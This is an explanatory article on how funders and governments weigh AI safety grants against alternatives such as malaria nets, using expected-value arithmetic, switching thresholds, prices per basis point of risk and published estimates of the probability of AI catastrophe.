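# Unverifiable parameters and the robustness of AI safety funding decisions

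## The decision and the numbers behind it

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many of its funders worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. To judge whether a grant is worth its cost, they need a rough estimate of how much it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe. That estimate depends on *unverifiable parameters*, which are numbers that no observation available before the decision, and perhaps none ever, could confirm.

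A funder who declines to estimate still decides where the money goes, and so acts as if the numbers were high enough or too low. The funder can, however, find out how much the guesses matter. Sometimes every number that a reasonable person could defend leads to the same choice, even though the estimate is very poor, while in other cases a small change in one guess reverses the choice.

### Who decides

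Much of the philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving, a funder that works with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It can make decisions quickly. A typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute was approved 12 days after the first conversation. The institute is meant to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Twelve days is enough time to check a budget and call some references, but not to establish the probability of human extinction, which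 might not be possible even with years of investigation.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving also raised its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, a decision it explains in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). GiveWell is a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes, mostly in global health, that save or improve the most lives per dollar. Coefficient Giving is therefore putting sums of the same order into programmes such as malaria nets and into reducing AI risk, which it has no way to measure.

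Governments make these decisions too. DSIT (2025), the British science and technology ministry, budgeted £66 million for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year until 2029/30. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the trade body techUK. Canada and Germany have together given 300 million Canadian dollars to a single non-profit, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

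Individual donors can choose a project themselves or leave the choice to a pooled fund. Longview, a philanthropic adviser, runs one such fund, and directed over $50 million in 2025 across its funds and advisory work, according to its *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Donors to a pooled fund don't have to assess grants themselves, but they still have to judge the reasoning of the people who do.

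### The basic estimate

Suppose a funder is considering a $10 million grant proposal and wants to know how many lives the grant would save on average. The numbers for the grant's effect are also hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

The calculation starts with the baseline probability *p*, the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within a stated period if this funding is not granted. This baseline already accounts for the safety work that would happen anyway. The period matters because a 1% chance by 2035 is far more alarming than a 1% chance by 2100. The arithmetic is the same for any period, so the example uses *p* = 1% without specifying one.

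Some of that risk may be impossible to remove. The tractable fraction, *f*, is the share that unlimited money and talent could remove. If *f* = 0.5, they could at best lower the probability from 1% to 0.5%.

The next number is the effect of the grant, *e*, the share of the tractable risk that the grant removes. This example uses 1 in 10,000. Only the reduction that wouldn't have happened without the grant counts, so if another funder would have paid the same researchers to do the same work, *e* is close to zero however good the work is. It can also be negative, because a grant adds risk if it helps a company build a dangerous system sooner.

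Each of these numbers is a share of the one before it, so we multiply them. The product of 1%, 1/2 and 1/10,000 is 0.0000005, so the grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by one chance in two million.

The last step is to multiply by the value at stake, *V*, which is what a catastrophe would destroy. The example counts only people now alive, roughly 8 billion of them. That gives the formula:

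benefit = *p* × *f* × *e* × *V*

= 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000

= 4,000 expected lives

Whether 4,000 lives is a lot depends on what else $10 million could do. The bar, *B*, is the benefit of the best alternative use of the money, measured in the same unit as *V*. If the alternative saves a life for every $5,000, then *B* is 2,000 lives. The rule is to fund the grant if its benefit exceeds *B*, and here the benefit is twice *B*.

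The $5,000 figure has better support than anything else in the example. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life with money GiveWell directed in 2022–2024 at between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. *Against Malaria Foundation* (GiveWell, 2026) estimates that GiveWell's largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, will avert about 67,000 deaths, or about $4,100 per death averted. At these prices, *B* ranges from about 1,800 to about 2,900 lives, and the AI grant exceeds *B* at every one of them.

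If anything, $5,000 is a demanding bar. Those figures describe programmes that are already funded, and an extra $10 million would go to the next programmes in line, which usually do less good per dollar. GiveWell put the Congo grant at about 16 times its benchmark, a fixed measure of value per dollar, but was willing to fund anything above 6 times. If deaths averted scale in the same way, saving a life through a grant that only just meets GiveWell's threshold costs about $11,000, and $10 million saves only about 900 lives. Funders do make comparisons at this margin. Coefficient Giving expects its 2026 funding for GiveWell to bring GiveWell's marginal grants roughly level with Coefficient Giving's own funding bar.

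Comparing expected lives saved hides a difference between the two options. Spending the $10 million on nets would save something like 2,000 people, most of them small children, while the AI grant would almost certainly save nobody but has a one in two million chance of making the difference for 8 billion. The rule puts both on the same scale because it uses only averages. A reader who objects to that disagrees with the rule itself, and better values for *p* or *e* won't resolve the disagreement.

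### Why the inputs resist checking

The baseline probability is hard to check because it concerns an event that happens at most once. Car crashes provide thousands of cases, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of twenty is soon exposed. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, and if the period passes without a catastrophe, that is what the forecasters who said 1% and 20% both expected. Such an outcome favours the lower number only weakly. Someone who began by considering the two forecasts equally likely to be right should end up at about 55 to 45 in favour of 1%, and this evidence would arrive long after the grant money was paid out.

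The difficulty with *f* and *e* is that they compare the actual world with one that nobody observes. For *f*, that is a world where people made every possible effort, and for *e*, it is the world without the grant, which nobody can observe once the funder pays.

Comparisons like this are sometimes possible. GiveWell has the same problem with malaria nets and has made considerable progress on it. Net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo reach different provinces at different times, so GiveWell's researchers could compare child deaths in nearby households on opposite sides of a province border, where only one side had recently received nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes the method and reports a significant fall in child deaths after campaigns. GiveWell also hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

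The AI safety grant in the example lowers the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 0.99995%. We cannot measure this effect by comparison, because there is no comparable world that went without the grant. Even if there were, one would not be enough. To detect a difference this small by the usual standards for a trial (5% significance, 80% power), an experimenter would need roughly 600 billion worlds in each arm.

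The value at stake, *V*, depends partly on facts about the future and partly on a moral judgement. We know roughly how many people are alive today, but not how many will be alive when a catastrophe comes or how many would have lived after it. Whether to include those later people is a moral question that no count could settle. The example leaves them out, so anyone who thinks they matter will find its figure far too low. Lives are also an awkward unit for a catastrophe that kills few people but permanently ruins humanity's prospects. More data might narrow the estimate of *p* a little, but it wouldn't help with the moral part of *V*.

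Much about an AI safety grant is easy to check. Ten million dollars would pay for 20 researchers at $250,000 a year each for two years. The funder can find out whether the organisation hired them, what it paid them and how many papers they produced. If the grant also trains newcomers, the funder can count how many of them found jobs in the field. A grant that does badly on all these measures is probably a bad one, but doing well on them doesn't establish *e*. Going from forty papers to an estimate of one ten-thousandth of the tractable risk requires a judgement that no one can audit.

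For malaria nets, much more of the chain from dollars to lives can be checked. GiveWell estimates that 8.4% of Congolese children die before the age of five, the average of three estimates at 6.8%, 9.0% and 9.3%. The differences between these sources are visible and small enough to work with. Survey data show more than 80% of infants sleeping under a net in the months after a campaign, and about half of them two years later. After some grants end, GiveWell compares what it predicted with what happened, in reviews that it calls "lookbacks" and discusses in its *Podcast Episode 29*.

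Even so, some of its inputs are uncertain. GiveWell is paying for 92 million nets but estimates that the country would have had only 46 million fewer without the grant. It names other funders' reaction to such a large grant as one of its main uncertainties, and no survey taken before the decision could measure that reaction. The AI estimate consists almost entirely of such inputs, whereas in the net estimate they correct a mostly measured quantity.

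### How uncertain the estimate is, and whether the decision would change

An estimate is robust if it barely changes when its inputs vary across their plausible ranges, meaning the values a decision-maker can't reasonably rule out. A decision is robust if the choice stays the same across those ranges. The choice depends only on whether the benefit is above or below the bar, so either kind of robustness can exist without the other.

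If the funder of the $10 million grant can only narrow *p* to between 1% and 10%, and *e* to between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500, then with *f* and *V* as before, the benefit could be anything from 4,000 to 800,000 lives. This is close to useless as an estimate, since the top is 200 times the bottom. But the decision is still easy, because even the lowest benefit is twice the bar of 2,000 lives, so the funder should make the grant.

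Suppose another grant has the same price but is half as effective, so that *e* is 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that the funder knows *p* is between 0.95% and 1.05%, and is certain of everything else. The benefit is then between 1,900 and 2,100 lives. That estimate is much tighter than a funder in this field could realistically expect, yet the right choice still changes in the middle of the range.

In the first case, more research on *p* would not change whether to fund the grant, though it could still affect how much to give or how the grant ranks against others above the bar. In the second case, research could change the decision, but this hardly matters because a wrong choice would lose at most 100 expected lives out of 2,000. The difficult case is a wide range that contains the bar, because the funder's choice may then be much worse than the alternative.

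Lowering the bottom of one range is enough to turn the easy case into the painful one. The first grant looked safe because the ranges began at *p* = 1% and *e* = 1 in 10,000. If a critic thinks *p* might be as low as 0.1%, the bottom of the range falls to 400 lives, well short of the bar, and the decision is no longer robust. A claim of robustness depends on the low ends of the ranges, so a sceptic should challenge those first.

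GiveWell's best guess for its Congo grant was 16 times the benchmark, far above its bar of 6 times. When GiveWell varied its assumptions in a sensitivity analysis, the middle half of the results ran from 5.4 to 20.8 times, nearly a fourfold spread. A quarter of the results were below 5.4, so more than a quarter fell short of the bar, and the decision isn't robust if it has to hold across the whole plausible range. GiveWell was comfortable with this spread because it expected the grant to stay above the bar in most plausible cases. That is a fair position, and few people would call the decision reckless.

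GiveWell says the research behind the grant made it more confident about how many children malaria kills in the Congo, which led it to make a larger grant that included provinces where the estimated value was closer to its funding threshold. Provinces far above the funding threshold would presumably have received nets either way. The extra evidence made a difference near the switching threshold, the value of an input at which the preferred choice changes.

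## Finding the point at which the decision would change

When people disagree about an AI safety grant, it is often quicker to start by calculating how likely a catastrophe would have to be for the grant to be worth making than by arguing about how likely one is, as they tend to do. An optimist and a pessimist can both accept the answer because it is arithmetic.

### Solving for the unknown

In the running example, the AI safety grant beats malaria nets if *p* × *f* × *e* × *V* is more than the bar of 2,000 lives. Dividing both sides by the 8 billion people at stake gives:

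*p* × *f* × *e* > 2,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000025

The grant therefore has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 2.5 in 10 million. With the example's numbers, it lowers the probability by 5 in 10 million.

Each input has its own switching threshold once the funder fixes the others. If *f* is 0.5 and *e* is 1 in 10,000, *p* has to be above 0.5%. If *f* is 0.5 and *p* is 1%, *e* has to be above 1 in 20,000. The threshold for the value at stake is 4 billion lives, so the grant would still break even if the catastrophe killed only half of humanity. The threshold for the bar is $2,500 per life, which is what the AI grant costs per expected life saved, so nets would have to cost less than that to be the better choice.

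A threshold for one input means little without the values of the others. This is how much of the tractable risk the $10 million has to remove under different assumptions about *p* and *f*:

| Baseline probability | Half the risk is tractable | A tenth is tractable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |

A sceptic in the bottom right corner needs the grant to do fifty times as much as the funder in the example does. So two people can agree completely about what the researchers will achieve and still disagree about whether to pay them. (What happens when several inputs move at once needs more care, and comes later.)

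The bar also depends on what would otherwise happen to the money. If it would go to a grant that only just meets GiveWell's threshold, the bar is about 900 lives, and with *p* at 1% and *f* at 0.5 the AI grant only has to remove about 1/44,000 of the tractable risk. If the money would otherwise sit in a bank account forever, any positive effect is enough, and a funder who forgets to name an alternative can easily end up making this comparison by mistake.

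If the grant does harm (*e* is negative), no value of *p* is high enough to justify it, and a higher *p* makes the grant worse.

### A price per basis point

Funders often express the bar as a price for reducing risk. A basis point is a reduction of one in ten thousand in the probability of catastrophe, and a microdoom is a reduction of one in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many people at $5,000 each would cost $4 billion, so the bar in the example is $4 billion per basis point, or $40 million per microdoom. The grant buys half a microdoom for $10 million, which is $20 million per microdoom or $2 billion per basis point, so it is again twice as good as the bar.

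A price like this makes grants easy to compare, but it depends on the value chosen for *V*. Someone who counts ten times as many lives should be willing to pay $40 billion for the same basis point. The price also rises with the cost of saving a life elsewhere, and at $11,000 a life it becomes $8.8 billion.

Absolute and relative reductions are also easy to confuse. If the risk is 1%, "reducing it by 1%" could mean lowering it to 0.99%, a reduction of one basis point, or to zero, a reduction of 100 basis points. At the example's bar, the first corresponds to $4 billion and the second to $400 billion.

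### Break-even analysis in government

Governments have long done this kind of calculation, because they often have to spend money or write rules against harms they can't measure. The term "switching value" comes from this work and appears in the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending. The American equivalent is Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issues to regulatory agencies. When an agency can't quantify an important benefit, the circular recommends "threshold" or "break-even" analysis, which means calculating how small that benefit could be before the rule's net benefit fell to zero. Readers may find two versions of the circular, because the Biden administration revised it in November 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text.

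Counter-terrorism shows how decisive the method can be. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), John Mueller and Mark Stewart put the increase in US homeland security spending after 2001 at $75 billion a year. They assumed that it reduced the risk by 45%, and considered attacks costing $100 million each, about the scale of the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010. The spending would break even only if, without it, terrorists would carry out 1,667 such attacks a year ($75 billion divided by 45% of $100 million), or more than four a day. This is clearly too many, even without a good model of terrorism. The result does depend on the size of the attack, though. At $200 billion each, closer to the cost of 11 September, one attack every 14 months or so would be enough. That still looks high, but it is much less implausible.

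Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have applied the method to AI. According to RAND, Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025) explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. A RAND study of March 2026, *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, applies break-even analysis to a national research programme.

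Suppose, for example, that the US government is considering a $10 billion programme of AI safety research, about three times the $3.3 billion that it invested in all non-defence AI research and development in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series by the Washington think tank CSIS. American agencies put the value of a statistical life, the sum that people pay per expected death avoided, at about $13 million. If the government counts only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, their lives are worth about $4,400 trillion by this measure. The programme then breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by a little over 2 in a million.

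To save lives as cheaply as malaria nets do, the same $10 billion would have to lower the probability by 250 in a million. This is more than 100 times the government's threshold, although the programme and its effects are identical. The government's threshold only requires the benefits to exceed the cost, which is a much weaker test than requiring that the money couldn't do more good elsewhere. A claim that AI safety spending "passes a cost-benefit test" usually refers to the weaker test.

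A government can also base its case on accidents far less severe than extinction. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal feature of complex systems. He cites scenarios from his earlier report with Frelinger, in which single incidents cost anything from millions of dollars to billions or more, but all fall well below a national catastrophe. If a typical serious incident cost $1 billion, the imaginary programme would pay for itself by preventing ten of them. This threshold is far easier to think about, because such incidents would happen often enough for an agency to count them and, after some years, at least see whether there had been ten to prevent. However, research that prevents ordinary accidents doesn't necessarily prevent extinction, so a programme could clear this threshold easily and do nothing about the risk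 that most worries funders in this field.

### Prices that funders have proposed

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster NunoSempere (2026) collected the prices that people had put on a basis point and then calculated his own. He wrote it for SoGive, an organisation that analyses charities, years before publishing it in July 2026, so some of its inputs are old.

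The prices he found vary enormously. A user called Linch, going by gut feeling about the grants then available, answered $100 million to $1 billion. Another, Khorton, started from the value of saving people now alive and got $3.5 billion, close to the $4 billion above. NunoSempere's own answer at the time was more than $70 billion. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point. At $5,000 a life, $200 trillion corresponds to 40 billion lives, five times the present population.

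Much of this disagreement is probably about which question a price per basis point is meant to answer, rather than about AI. NunoSempere distinguishes three. One is what it would be worth to save the world if a year of life is worth $50,000 to $100,000 or more, which gives a huge number. Another is how much a funder could pay and still match the cheapest ways of saving lives today, which cost about $5,000 per life. The third, which he says a funder with a fixed budget for existential risk should ask, is how cheaply the next dollar can reduce that risk. By comparison, he once estimated that a good pair of headphones was worth at least $6,000 to him, and says he would pay that if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500. He suspects that people who mix up these questions have overvalued projects aimed at the long-term future.

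The arithmetic can also go wrong. NunoSempere cites a model by the research group Rethink Priorities in which, by default, $8 billion to $20 billion buys a 0.6% reduction in existential risk, and he converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But if 0.6% means 60 basis points, the price is $133 million to $333 million per basis point. Anyone who used the smaller figure as a benchmark would reject many grants that would pass under the larger one.

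To set his own thresholds, NunoSempere first imagines that everyone trying to reduce existential risk spends all their money and brings the risk to zero. That would be a good outcome, so a funder should be glad to buy risk reduction at the average price this implies. With $3 billion to $15 billion available and a total risk of 7% to 30% over roughly the next century, he gets about $5.4 million per basis point. He suggests enthusiastically funding anything cheaper.

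At the other extreme, he imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. The geometric means of these ranges are about 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000. The total is about $32 trillion, or $3.2 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He would definitely not fund anything more expensive.

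He puts technical AI safety research, of the kind done by graduates of MATS, a programme that trains new researchers, between the two. He assumes that the AI safety community has 300 to 10,000 members, who cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year each and have worked for 3 to 7 years on average, and that it has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Dividing the cost of the community by the reduction gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive added a note disputing all four inputs, and suspected, for example, that the community was smaller and had achieved more.

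His models give these results:

| Threshold | Median cost per basis point | Mean cost per basis point | Cost implied by mean reduction per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available money for all the risk | $4.2 million | $5.4 million | $3.5 million |
| Technical AI safety research | $26.7 million | $94 billion | $7.4 million |
| Mega Manhattan project | $3.2 billion | $6.6 billion | $1.5 billion |

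The figure in the middle row is so large because it is the mean of a very uncertain cost. In some of the model's draws the community has achieved almost nothing, so the cost per basis point is extremely high, and a few such draws dominate the mean. A funder with a fixed sum to spend should instead average the reduction that the sum buys, because that is the expected benefit. By that measure the benchmark is $7.4 million per basis point. The grant in the running example costs $2 billion per basis point, about 270 times as much, even though it is comfortably more cost-effective than malaria nets.

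Before dropping the grant, the funder should check that the two figures rest on the same assumptions. The example assumes a total risk of 1%, half of which is removable, while NunoSempere assumes at least 7%. His lowest threshold is especially sensitive to the total risk. A higher risk lowers the acceptable price per basis point, because a fixed amount of money has to cover more basis points. If the total risk were only 1%, the same $3 billion to $15 billion would allow $30 million to $150 million per basis point. More money in the field also raises the acceptable price.

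The upper threshold has a similar weakness. NunoSempere argues that a solution costing more than the threshold could not scale up to remove the whole risk even if all of humanity worked on it, and he takes that as a sign of gross inefficiency. This makes sense if the risk is 100%. But if the risk is 1%, it amounts to only a hundred basis points, and humanity could spend $320 billion on removing each one for a total of $32 trillion. He also concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend doesn't strictly imply a limit for a small donor. The threshold is still useful for catching hopeless proposals, but a funder with a low estimate of the risk should not treat it as a firm cut-off.

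### Knowing which side the truth is on

The main objection to this approach is that a threshold is useful only to someone who can tell whether the true value is above or below it. A funder who learns that the grant must remove 1 in 20,000 of the tractable risk, but has no idea whether it removes 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 2 million, is not much closer to a decision.

This is a fair objection, but judging whether a number is above or below a threshold takes less knowledge than estimating it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, defends break-even analysis on these grounds in "The Limits of Quantification" (2014). A regulator who can't estimate a benefit may still know a lower or upper bound for it, or a comparable case, and sometimes that is enough to decide. Mueller and Stewart's threshold of 1,667 attacks a year is far above any upper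 bound a reasonable person would set.

The threshold for an AI safety grant can be easier to judge when restated as the total spending needed to remove all of the tractable risk. If $10 million removes 1 in 20,000 of that risk, then at the same rate $200 billion would remove all of it. Someone who thinks another $200 billion, well spent, would likely do that should probably fund a typical grant, because the first $10 million presumably does at least as much good as the last. The sceptic's threshold of 1 in 400 implies a total of only $4 billion, which Coefficient Giving would spend in about four years at its 2026 rate. A sceptic who finds it incredible that one funder could remove all of the tractable risk in four years has some reason to decline the grant, though not a conclusive one, since early grants could be much more effective than later ones.

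The judgement is no easier when the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range. NunoSempere's range for technical safety research runs from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, so we can't tell from it whether the research costs less than a bar of $100 million. Most people also have no feeling for the difference between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20,000, and when they hear that a grant needs "only" a tiny effect, they are inclined to agree that it must have one. But a low threshold isn't evidence that the grant meets it, because a $10 million grant is also tiny compared with the problem, and its true effect could easily be a hundred times smaller than the threshold.

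Evidence about intermediate steps can sometimes help, mostly by ruling grants out. NunoSempere suggests comparing fellowship applicants who just made the bar for acceptance with those who just missed it. If the accepted applicants did no better, the fellowship probably adds little, and *e* is close to zero whatever anyone thinks about AI.

Stating thresholds in advance also shows critics how far they must move an estimate to change a decision. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large philanthropic fund backed by the owners of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published some of the probabilities behind its grants. One was a 15% chance that, if someone developed artificial general intelligence by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe. The fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that moved its probabilities far enough, because shifts of that size would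 change how it gave. The prize ended when FTX collapsed that November. The idea was good, since most funders never disclose what would change their minds. But the prize rewarded persuading the fund's judges, who had no more access to the true probability than the entrants did.

### Whether to fund, how much, and which project

A funder who can choose the size of a grant needs a different threshold from one deciding whether to make a grant of fixed size. Suppose that doubling the grant to $20 million would raise *e* from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000. The larger grant would save 5,000 expected lives, while $20 million spent on nets would save 4,000, so it passes the test. But the first $10 million accounts for 4,000 of the 5,000 lives. The second $10 million would save only 1,000 more, compared with 2,000 if spent on nets, so the funder should stop at $10 million. To decide how much to give, the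 funder has to compare the bar with what the last dollar achieves, not with the average for the whole grant. Whether to spend anything depends on the first dollar, and in a model by the economist Charles Jones, covered later, the best amount can be zero.

Choosing between two AI safety projects is easier if both address the same risk, because *p*, *f* and *V* are then the same for both and cancel out. Suppose that a rival project also costs $10 million but removes 1 in 5,000 of the tractable risk instead of 1 in 10,000. The rival is twice as good whether the probability of catastrophe is 20% or 0.01%. Someone with a fixed budget for AI safety can therefore ignore that probability and consider only which researchers will achieve more. If the rival works on preventing pandemics, the probabilities matter again, although *V* still cancels as long as both catastrophes would destroy the same thing.

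The behaviour of other funders does not cancel out of the comparison. NunoSempere originally wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that mostly supports AI safety, as the benchmark. He dropped it partly because the value of an extra dollar there falls as the fund receives more money, and because the fund spends only about an hour on each grant. His replacement, technical safety research, is not a fixed benchmark either. If another billionaire paid for all the plausible research of that kind, it would no longer be an alternative use of anyone else's money. Funders can also try to exploit each other. When two of them share a favourite project but have different second choices, each does better by waiting for the other to fund the favourite. If both wait, it gets no money from either.

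## Setting a range for the probability of catastrophe

The $10 million grant in the running example beats malaria nets if the baseline probability *p* is above 0.5% and the other inputs keep their example values. Published estimates of *p* range from almost zero to 99.9%, partly because people disagree a lot and partly because they are answering different questions.

### The event, the period and the baseline

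An estimate of *p* must refer to the same event as the value at stake, *V*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey on AI catastrophes that kill, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. If *V* is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, the grant requires *p* to be above 5% rather than 0.5%.

Some definitions are much broader. In an MIT study described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the grant would save only 50 expected lives even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, so these probabilities can't be compared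 directly with the example's threshold, even though 10% is far above it.

Risk also accumulates over time. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years and 7% over 75. Some people don't seem to adjust for this. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical answer was 5% whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Perhaps respondents expect nearly all of the risk to fall within those 100 years. Later risk mostly affects how much future there is to save. A longer period doesn't automatically favour the grant, because *e* must cover the same period, and two years of research paid for now will probably remove a smaller share of the risk in 2090 than of the risk in 2030.

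In the example, *p* is the probability of catastrophe if everyone else's safety work goes ahead, a condition that many alarming estimates don't include. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70%, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). If he thought such measures had an even chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10%, the right value of *p* would be 40%.

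Small changes in wording may also matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a question from the 2023 survey to an audience at Harvard, but added the word "unimpeded". The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the added word.

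### What surveys and tournaments have found

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its main question about catastrophe asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The 1,321 who answered this question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

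AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and 2,052 (10%) responded. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The median estimate was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

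The median doubled, but the mean barely moved. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in the new round gave a probability of at least 10%. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% did so in 2023, depending on the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few percent of respondents change their minds.

Critics of these surveys suspect that worried researchers are more likely to reply, but we can calculate the largest effect this could have on the mean. In the 2024 round, 1,489 people, about 7.5% of those invited, answered some version of the question, and their mean was 18.2%. If everyone else would have answered 0%, the mean would still be about 1.4%, well above the grant's threshold, although the median would be zero. A funder who thinks all the researchers are equally likely to be right should use the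 mean, because the benefit of the grant is proportional to *p*. Even a representative sample of researchers could be wrong about the risk.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry for the Future Fund's prize, Bates argues that means are misleading here. He allows for wide uncertainty in the conditional probability of each step towards catastrophe. His best estimate is 1.6%, and he finds it more likely than not that the risk is below 3%. His approach is useful for describing the uncertainty, but a funder still needs a mean. A funder who considers 0.1% and 20% equally likely to be right should put about 10% into the formula.

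The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, spent months trying to persuade each other. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, summarises their estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, despite financial incentives to persuade others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to broader differences in worldview, so more months of discussion would probably not have produced a single number.

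FRI now surveys a regular panel of experts. In May and June 2026 it asked them about the catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030:

| Progress by 2030 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. To combine them into a single number, we need the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 post about the panel, says the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario lies between the other two, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because it combines medians with averages, and because experts were predicting how the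 panel would later describe the state of AI, which isn't quite the same as giving each scenario a probability.

A range based only on experts' best guesses is likely to be too narrow, because it leaves out each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this uncertainty accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all of the panel's questions. Disagreement between experts accounted for the other half.

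### Individual researchers

Individual estimates have received a lot of attention since September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. These are some of the numbers that appeared in the press that autumn:

| Researcher | Estimate | Event | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | Extinction | Potentially within a decade |
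| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | Not given |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% | Catastrophe or extinction | Next several decades |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | Not given |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% | Extinction | Potentially within five years |
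| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% | Catastrophe or extinction | In his lifetime |
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% | Extinction | Within a century, unless humanity changes course |

Hinton's figure comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Hubinger's from the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Nanda's from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Irving's from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The other figures come from Mint, an Indian newspaper.

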